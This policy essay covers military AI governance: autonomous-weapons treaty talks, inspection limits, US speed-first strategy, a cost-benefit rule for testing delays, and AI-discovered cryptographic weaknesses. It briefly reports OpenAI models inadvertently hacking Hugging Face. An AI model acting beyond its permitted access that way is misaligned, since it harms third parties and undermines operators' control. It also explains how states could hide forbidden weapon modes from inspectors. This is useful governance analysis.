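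On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on "an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, Løvold reported. Support for a treaty is narrower than the vote suggests, because an instrument may be voluntary. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

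The CCW's review conference then met in Geneva from 16 November. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards binding rules with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The talks ended on 21 November with a weaker result. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether to make it binding.

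The states behind this compromise hold quite different positions. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia holds that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. China has backed further rules if everyone agrees to them, and was not among the five states that voted no in October. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* complained of obstacles from the military powers, but said that a protocol "remains a possibility".

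Even a strong protocol would leave out much of military AI, because the CCW talks concern lethal autonomous weapons. They don't cover the hypothetical program as long as a person decides what to do with its marks, or software that estimates civilian casualties. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing a chance to connect the weapons talks with wider discussions of military AI.

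### Declarations on military AI and nuclear weapons

Those wider discussions have taken place mainly at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The two largest military powers, the United States and China, both endorsed the first summit's document, but only the United States endorsed the second, and neither endorsed the third, in A Coruña, Spain. According to Digital Pakistan's *US and China reject AI warfare rules at summit*, 35 of the 85 countries attending agreed to the third summit's 20 principles, which include clear command structures, risk assessment and training. The total had reached 40 when the Singapore research school RSIS (2026) compared the three summits, and 45 states appear on the Spanish government's later list for REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

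| Text | Date | Support | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action | February 2023 | More than 50 states, including the US and China | None |
| US-led Political Declaration on military AI | November 2023 | More than 50 states, not China | None |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action | September 2024 | More than 60 states, including the US but not China | None |
| US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons | 16 November 2024 | The two presidents | Political commitment |
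| REAIM Pathways to Action | February 2026 | 45 states, neither the US nor China | None |
| CCW experts' elements | 4 September 2026 | Consensus | None by themselves |
| CCW mandate for 2027–2028 | 21 November 2026 | Consensus | Directs the talks; binds no weapon |

At their meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had gone further, promising human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. "Informing" can cover warning systems, whereas the Lima wording, like the ban in the US Senate's draft, covers only the decision itself.

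The Lima statement is still useful. Officials on both sides can cite it against anyone who proposes automatic launch, and neither country has to give up a weapon it is known to want. But neither government can inspect the other's command system, and a later president could abandon the commitment without a vote in Congress.

### What states can verify

Arms inspectors have usually counted objects. Under New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Missiles are large and take years to build, so they are easier to count than autonomous drones, which may look exactly like remotely piloted ones and differ only in a software setting.

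Suppose a state owns 500 drones and has secretly enabled a forbidden mode on 25 of them. Inspectors who examined 60 drones at random would have a better than 95% chance of finding at least one of the 25, if they could recognise the mode. The owner could avoid detection by turning the mode off before the visit and restoring it with a software update the next day. Full access to the code wouldn't solve this problem, and few armed forces would grant it, since a rival could copy the model.

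Some limits are easier to check because they leave physical or public traces. For example, inspectors can see whether a weapon lacks the radio link needed for remote supervision, and satellites can show where a state has deployed its drones. A limit on where or how long a weapon may operate is therefore easier to monitor than a rule about how it chooses targets, though a ship or aircraft near the border can still switch modes unseen.

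Records of approved software can help investigators after an incident. A state could give a neutral body a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved version, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. If a weapon later hit a civilian ship, investigators could compare that fingerprint with the fingerprint of the software recovered or disclosed. A match would show that the file was the approved one, but it wouldn't prove that the weapon was running that file at the time unless tamper-resistant hardware in the weapon had recorded what was running.

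Notification does not require inspectors. Since 1988, the United States has had an agreement with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, that each side will give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. States could similarly announce the area and dates of large exercises with autonomous drones. A rival could check these details by satellite, and its commanders would be less likely to mistake the exercise for an attack. Notice would do less to prevent deliberate deception, because a state could still disguise a real attack as an exercise.

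Hotlines let a government explain an accident. The opponents in Payne's simulated crises did not know when an escalation was unintended. A call could tell them, though they would still have to decide whether to believe it. The other side may also refuse the call, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart tried to reach him in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. No call can interrupt two programs that react to each other in seconds, so a hotline works best when the software on both sides stops at an agreed point and waits for people.

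The 1972 agreement between the US and Soviet navies on incidents at sea is an encouraging precedent. It set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other, and the two navies met regularly to review violations. Neither had to reveal how its ships worked. Similar rules for uncrewed vessels could cover safe distances, warning signals and what a vessel should do if it loses contact with its operator.

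Rivals could go a little further by sharing test methods. Two of them might agree on a list of harmless events that a warning program must not report as an attack, such as a flock of birds, a lost airliner or a faulty satellite. Each would then run the tests in private. One side could lie about its results, but it would gain little from having a program that raises false alarms. A modest start has some diplomatic support. At the CCW's preparatory meeting in September, the United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law of war to autonomous weapons, and India wanted a forum for sharing national practice.

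### The case for a treaty and the case for national rules

Supporters of a binding treaty argue that the existing law of war leaves too much to interpretation. It doesn't specify, for example, how much a commander must know before releasing a weapon that picks its own targets. According to *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), users will probably not know who or what such a weapon will strike, or when and where. A treaty could settle the question for all its parties and would be harder to abandon than a national policy such as the 2024 US framework.

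A treaty can influence governments that never sign it, because suppliers and allies may refuse to take part in what it forbids. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is the usual example. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most other states did and many destroyed their stocks. Such commitments also have limits. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

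Opponents answer that the technology changes too quickly for a fixed treaty text, and that states face different dangers. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. In some cases they might, since a more accurate weapon may need fewer shots, but no government has shared the test results needed to confirm this. The United States and Russia can make the stronger practical argument that a treaty without the main military powers would mostly bind the states least likely to use these weapons on a large scale.

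National rules can be more detailed than a treaty. A test office can set a pass mark for how one version of a program performs in snow and change it the next month, which a conference of 128 states could not do. But national rules do nothing about a rival's faulty warning system, and other states have little reason to trust rules they can't read.

The two approaches are therefore less opposed than the debate in Geneva suggests. A treaty would be most useful for a few clear prohibitions, such as a ban on weapons that nobody can stop or confine to an area, while national offices tested everything else. States that want a treaty could also leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere by majority vote, as they did over mines. They would probably get a stronger text, but without the countries whose forces are most likely to meet in a crisis. A modest agreement between Washington and Beijing on notification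 and pauses would do more to prevent two automated forces from escalating by accident than a treaty signed by a hundred other states, though the wider treaty would matter more for keeping cheap autonomous weapons from spreading to smaller wars.

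## Weighing the gains of speed against the risks

Even if a state reaches an agreement with a rival, it must still decide how long to test its own systems before using them. Longer testing may prevent a lethal failure, but it also leaves troops without a tool that might have protected them. Since January 2026, US policy has leaned towards speed.

### The case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of War's AI strategy on 9 January 2026. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told the department it had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He gave no estimate of either risk. He ordered the department to favour speed without distinguishing between a program that drafts letters and an interceptor that can kill a friendly aircrew. However, the order doesn't suspend any law or mean that every risk is acceptable.

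Much of the argument for speed rests on what rivals are doing. The White House claims in NSPM-11 that competitors have been deploying military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties" while bureaucracy held US agencies back. An army that needs ten minutes to locate an enemy gun is at a serious disadvantage against one that needs two, however carefully it tested its software. Cyber defenders face the same problem. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a joint statement from June 2026: "The timeline is not years, it is months". A defender who takes a year to approve a tool for finding software flaws may be attacked before they can use it.

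Delay can also lead to deaths outside combat. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with software that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, for example because the pilot has passed out. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Engineers had worked on the idea since the 1980s, so introducing it earlier would probably have saved others. The software follows rules that people wrote and isn't a learned system, but delaying a learned system with similar benefits would also lead to avoidable deaths.

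The last argument for speed is that people learn things from using a system that they can't learn from testing it. Hegseth wants AI in operators' hands, feedback "within days not years", and updates that arrive faster than the enemy can adapt. Testers can copy the camouflage an enemy used last month, but they can't reproduce how an opponent who watches the system work will change tactics every week.

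After the Pentagon moved its AI office into the research department in August 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* called for adoption at scale and warned against treating AI applications like science experiments. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, who runs the research department, thinks the Pentagon has historically under-deployed AI.

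### How the strategy rewards speed

Hegseth backed the argument with incentives. The strategy launched seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. One of them, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

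The strategy also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and told staff to approach trade-offs between risks as if the country were at war. The strategy sets no expiry date for the board's waivers. It also leaves unclear whether the board can waive the senior review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. The directive is department policy rather than statute, but it lets only the deputy secretary waive that review.

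Hegseth ordered measures of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and "mission impact", and future funding is to depend mainly on the last two. Inkstick, an outlet critical of the strategy, complains that it measures success by how fast the department adopts technology, "not by reliability or performance". The complaint goes too far, since mission impact is a kind of performance, but it is partly right because none of the four measures is an error rate. A targeting aid that staff use all day would score well on usage even if it were often wrong, and its managers would have little reason to look for the mistakes.

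The urgency affects organisations as well as software. The organisers of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command intend to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. Vincent reported that they wrote that the secretary can delegate authorities he already has if Congress doesn't pass the legislation the command needs.

### The case for caution

Some failures can't be undone. A unit can recover from a slow month, but if it shoots down its own helicopter, improving the system quickly afterwards won't help the people on board. A wrongful strike may also lead the other side to retaliate before anyone has established that it was a mistake.

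Copies of a system also fail together, whereas human crews make many mistakes but rarely the same one at the same time. Suppose an army has 100 drones, and on any given day each has a 1% chance of misidentifying friendly troops. If the failures are independent, the army should expect an average of one a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all 100 drones run the same model and fail only in an unusual light that occurs one day in a hundred, the average is still one failure a day, but all 100 drones fail on the same day.

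Supporters of speed can reply that a fix also reaches every copy at once. This is a real advantage of software, since engineers can update 100 drones overnight, far faster than anyone could retrain 100 crews. But someone has to notice the fault first, which takes longer when secrecy keeps units from comparing their failures.

Losing trust can delay a programme for longer than testing would have. In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. California suspended the company's permits and accused it of withholding information about the accident. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business 14 months after the crash. A military programme could suffer a similar setback if troops stopped using its system or an ally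 banned the system from its bases. Trust between governments and suppliers matters too. Michael Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, questioned what the United States gains by depriving itself of the talent and technology of Anthropic, which he described as one of the world's leading AI companies.

A rival gains from fielding AI quickly only if its systems work. If the other side fields a program that shoots at its own tanks, copying its schedule makes little sense. Units also learn from using a system only where they can see its errors. An analyst can check a bad summary against the original messages, but a commander who bombs the wrong building may never learn what was inside.

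Those who want speed argue that cautious people often compare AI with perfection, and this objection is hard to dismiss. The alternative to the hypothetical vehicle-marking program is usually a tired corporal who has been watching video for nine hours. If the corporal misses more vehicles and wrongly reports more tractors than the program does, every month of further testing keeps the worse system in use. The only way to find out whether the corporal does worse is to measure both.

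### What recent wars and deployments show

Few public figures compare the two, and most of those come from people with a stake in the result.

The best-known US figure concerns Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, had matched the output of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of about 2,000. Even if the estimate is generous, the saving in staff is very large. But the baseline was two decades old, so some of the saving reflects better networks, sensors and databases as well as AI. The comparison also measures only the amount of work done, not how many of the targets were correct.

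Bloomberg reported the same year that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while the software managed about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. One user could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. Maven has changed a lot since then, so these numbers are a poor guide to its present accuracy. But they show that a system can speed up a headquarters while being worse than people at one of the tasks done there.

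In Ukraine, the clearest reported gain comes from software that steers a drone over the last stretch to its target after jamming has cut the pilot's radio link. CSIS reported in 2025 that about 70–80% of drones with this software hit their targets, compared with 10–20% of drones that a pilot steers all the way. At those rates, a unit needs fewer than two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. CSIS published no controlled trial, and crews may send the better drones against easier targets, but that probably does not explain all of such a large difference. The gain comes from a fairly narrow kind of autonomy, since a person usually picks the target before the software takes over.

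The evidence from Gaza is more troubling. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces, said in 2023 that an AI system had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas analysts had once produced 50 a year. These figures measure only output. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted unnamed intelligence officers who said another system, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said a sample check had found the system right about 90% of the time, and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each name. If the sample was representative, up to about 3,700 people were marked wrongly. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as aids for analysts. No outside body has been able to check either account.

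Failures are even harder to count. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are well documented because they killed allied and American aircrew, which led to inquiries. The recent public cases are mostly civilian. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner. Armed forces have no general duty to publish their failures, so the shortage of recent military examples is weak evidence that their systems are safe.

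The gains are therefore real in at least some jobs, and largest where the software does something that a human operator can't because their signal is jammed or they are overworked. There is still no independent measurement of speed and errors together against the best available alternative. The Pentagon wants its evaluation harness to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, which would provide much of what is missing.

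### A rule for deciding when to wait

An agency can still make the trade-off explicit. Delay pays if:

fall in the probability of failure × harm of a failure > benefit lost by waiting

Suppose a system brings 10 units of benefit a month. The units could be money or lives, so long as the harm is in the same ones. One in ten such systems has a serious flaw that will eventually cause a disaster. Three more months of testing would find and fix 6 in 10 of these flaws, which cuts the probability of a disaster from 10% to 4%. Waiting loses 3 × 10 = 30 units, so it pays only if:

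0.06 × harm > 30, or harm > 500

If a failure would cost 200 units, the agency should field the system now. If it would cost 2,000, it should wait.

The agency often has a third choice, which is to use the system in a limited way for those three months, for example to warn troops but not to support strikes. Suppose this keeps 40% of the benefit and adds no risk of failure. Delaying full use then loses only 60% of 30 units, or 18, and the threshold falls to 18 ÷ 0.06 = 300. The table shows the expected result of each choice. It leaves out the benefits after the third month, which are the same for all three choices, so a negative number doesn't mean the system is worthless.

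| Harm of a failure | Full use now | Wait three months | Limited use for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +10 | −8 | +4 |
| 400 | −10 | −16 | −4 |
| 600 | −30 | −24 | −12 |

Waiting is never the best option, because limited use reduces risk by the same amount and also provides 12 units of benefit. This assumes that limited use is harmless. If it added one percentage point to the probability of failure, the threshold for choosing it over full use would rise to 360, and above 1,200 waiting would be better.

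The rule also shows which delays are wasteful. Three months of testing may lower the probability of failure, but three months of waiting for permission to use a network doesn't. That wait loses 30 units and is never worthwhile, however much harm a failure would do. Much of the frustration behind the January strategy concerns such delays, and removing them is the easiest way to go faster without adding risk.

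Adding up gains and losses also has a moral weakness, because the total doesn't show who gets the gains and who suffers the losses. The benefit of a faster targeting aid goes mostly to the army that uses it, while civilians near the target suffer much of the harm. An official could make almost any system pass by giving those civilians' deaths less weight.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

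Since nobody knows in practice that testing will cut the probability from 10% to 4%, it helps to work out how large the reduction would have to be to justify the delay. If a failure would cause a loss of 1,000 units, waiting is worthwhile when three months of testing cut its probability by more than 3 percentage points. Engineers may be able to judge whether a reduction of that size is plausible even if they can't give an exact figure.

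Engineers may disagree about the reduction without affecting the decision. Suppose one expects a reduction of 1 point and would wait only if the harm would exceed 3,000 units, while another expects 8 points and would wait if it would exceed 375. Both would field the system if the harm would be 200 units, and both would wait if it would be 5,000. Their disagreement matters only if the harm would be between 375 and 3,000 units. In that case, a short, cheap trial that shows whose estimate is closer could be more useful than another month of argument.

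The method doesn't work when the possible harm is enormous, because people can justify either waiting or deploying by choosing a tiny probability that nobody can check. If a failure could start a war that does a million units of harm, reducing the risk by 0.003 percentage points is enough to justify the delay. Showing that a risk is that small would take roughly 100,000 trials without a failure. But if three months without the system carried a 0.01% chance of losing that war, the expected harm from waiting would be 100 units, more than three times the ordinary benefit.

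When the answer depends on an uncertain probability of harm, it is better to look for measures that work whichever estimate is right. Limiting how much damage the system can do, or how long it runs before a person checks it, reduces the harm, so the probability matters less.

### Staged fielding, limits, waivers and bans

Staged fielding means giving a system to a few users, watching what happens and widening its use if the results are good. It suits cases where people can learn what they need to know by using the system, and where failures are visible, fairly frequent and small. Suppose the hypothetical vehicle-marking program fails in 1% of uses, and the army plans stages of 30, 300 and 3,000 uses, stopping to investigate at the first failure. The program has a 74% chance of completing the first stage without a failure, but less than a 4% chance of completing the first two. The army would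 almost certainly discover the problem before the third stage, in which it could expect about 30 failures.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) observes that NSPM-11 treats speed and safety as processes that can run in parallel, whereas older rules required a programme to pass each review before moving on to the next. Staged fielding is the best example of how that can work, since early users benefit from the system while testers gather evidence. But it won't reveal a weakness that an enemy has found and is waiting to exploit until the whole army depends on the system. It also provides little evidence about failures that occur only at large scale, such as thousands of drones crowding the same radio frequencies.

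Limiting where a system is used, or for what tasks, works well when testers know which conditions make its behaviour uncertain. For example, they may have tested a program thoroughly over desert but never over snow. Small Wars Journal expects the revised weapons directive to set limits by task, relaxing its standards for non-lethal or lower-risk systems while "retaining" a human in the loop for lethal ones. The existing directive doesn't require a human in the loop, so this would be a new limit. It would also rule out some defensive weapons that have to fire within seconds, unless the drafters made an exception. Limits work badly when the boundary between known and uncertain behaviour is unclear, because commanders under pressure will extend a useful tool to nearby areas where it may not be reliable.

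An emergency waiver with an expiry date is meant for uncertainty about the need rather than about the system. If an enemy begins sending drones against a base every night, an interceptor that was worth 10 units a month may now be worth 100. In the earlier example, a three-month delay would then lose 300 units of benefit, and the threshold would rise from 500 to 5,000. The risk of failure hasn't changed, and may still be unknown, but the benefit now justifies accepting much more of it. When the attacks stop, that justification disappears, so the waiver should lapse. NSPM-11 limits waivers for suppliers to a year and requires the agency head to report each one. Waivers of safety tests for weapons should have conditions at least as strict, and probably a much shorter limit, such as 90 days.

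Bans suit cases where nobody can run a realistic trial, a single failure would be catastrophic, and the benefit of using AI is small or doubtful. The decision to launch nuclear weapons meets all three conditions. The great advantage of a ban is that nobody has to estimate the probability of failure. But a ban gives up any benefit for as long as it lasts, and rivals may not follow it. Banning all autonomous interceptors would be a poor choice, because armies can test them, confine them to an area and switch them off, and crews would die without them.

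An agency can combine these measures. It might allow the hypothetical program only over desert, give it to one battalion first, permit a 90-day exception if a brigade comes under attack in the mountains, and forbid anyone to connect it directly to a weapon.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

These measures all address the danger of a system going wrong, but a model can also be dangerous because it works. Encryption protects military orders, bank payments and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that take too long for anyone to solve. A model that finds a faster way to solve them helps both defenders, who can replace the encryption, and attackers, who can read the messages.

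In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, starting with critical systems.

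The companies did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

In July, Anthropic had been much more open about similar work. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so other researchers could study the published work without attackers gaining anything to exploit. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, which is a good reason to treat them differently.

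Officials had already sent mixed signals. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, said in a joint statement with two other government offices that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. The same day, the agency separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) also calls the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". The two messages are compatible, because a serious danger can still be some way off, but many readers didn't see them that way. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence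 that AI had cracked modern encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

### The reported request to pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report by the next day, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

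VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gives a similar account but also names Google, to a lesser extent, among the companies that had reported unexpectedly fast progress. He writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. It is unclear whether all of them paused. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 8 December the agency disputed the reports and insisted that it was not slowing AI.

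Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, argues against slowing research (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, and accepts that defenders may need time before details are published. But she distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing the research behind it. People trust a cipher because it has survived decades of attempts to break it, and if researchers stop looking for weaknesses, they stop producing that evidence. She also argues that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the subject, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

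The events of December partly support her. Two companies separately found weaknesses, which suggests that others with comparable models could too, although it is unclear from the statement whether both found the same ones. If the companies had stopped looking in the spring, defenders would not have received the warning.

The fear of theft is a better argument for restricting work on an attack after it has been discovered than for restricting the search for one. Once defenders know which algorithms to replace, making the attack faster and cheaper teaches them relatively little but makes it far more useful to a thief. A restriction on refining attacks against algorithms in use, ending when critical systems have switched to replacements, is therefore easier to justify than an open-ended pause on all cryptographic research. Work that tests the replacement standards should continue, because governments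 and companies are about to depend on them.

Neither kind of pause protects information that attackers already hold. According to the NSA release, adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later. They collect more each month that the old encryption stays in use, so replacing it matters more than pausing.

Switching has its own risks. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears that a rushed migration could take down important systems, without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000 computer fixes. He blames much of the panic on secrecy, because people had no official list of affected algorithms and relied on hints and rumours. One engineer tried to infer which algorithms were affected from the NSA's guidance on which methods to remove. The security expert Bruce Schneier passed on a report from a source he considered reliable that a common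 standard called P-256 was "broken". Cryptographers use that word for any attack that beats the promised level of security, even an impractical one, so the report doesn't necessarily contradict VandeHei.

The government could have reduced the confusion by naming the algorithms to replace first while keeping the methods secret. Attackers would have learned where to look, but they already had a fair idea from the guidance.

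The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws that its agencies discover, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He has no evidence that the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, and only people with access to classified information could say whether it did. Because the agency gains from codes it can break, he wants people outside the intelligence services to help make these decisions.

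VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He considers this smart, proactive governance. It may be, but here too nobody outside can check whether officials stopped the right models or what losses the delay caused.
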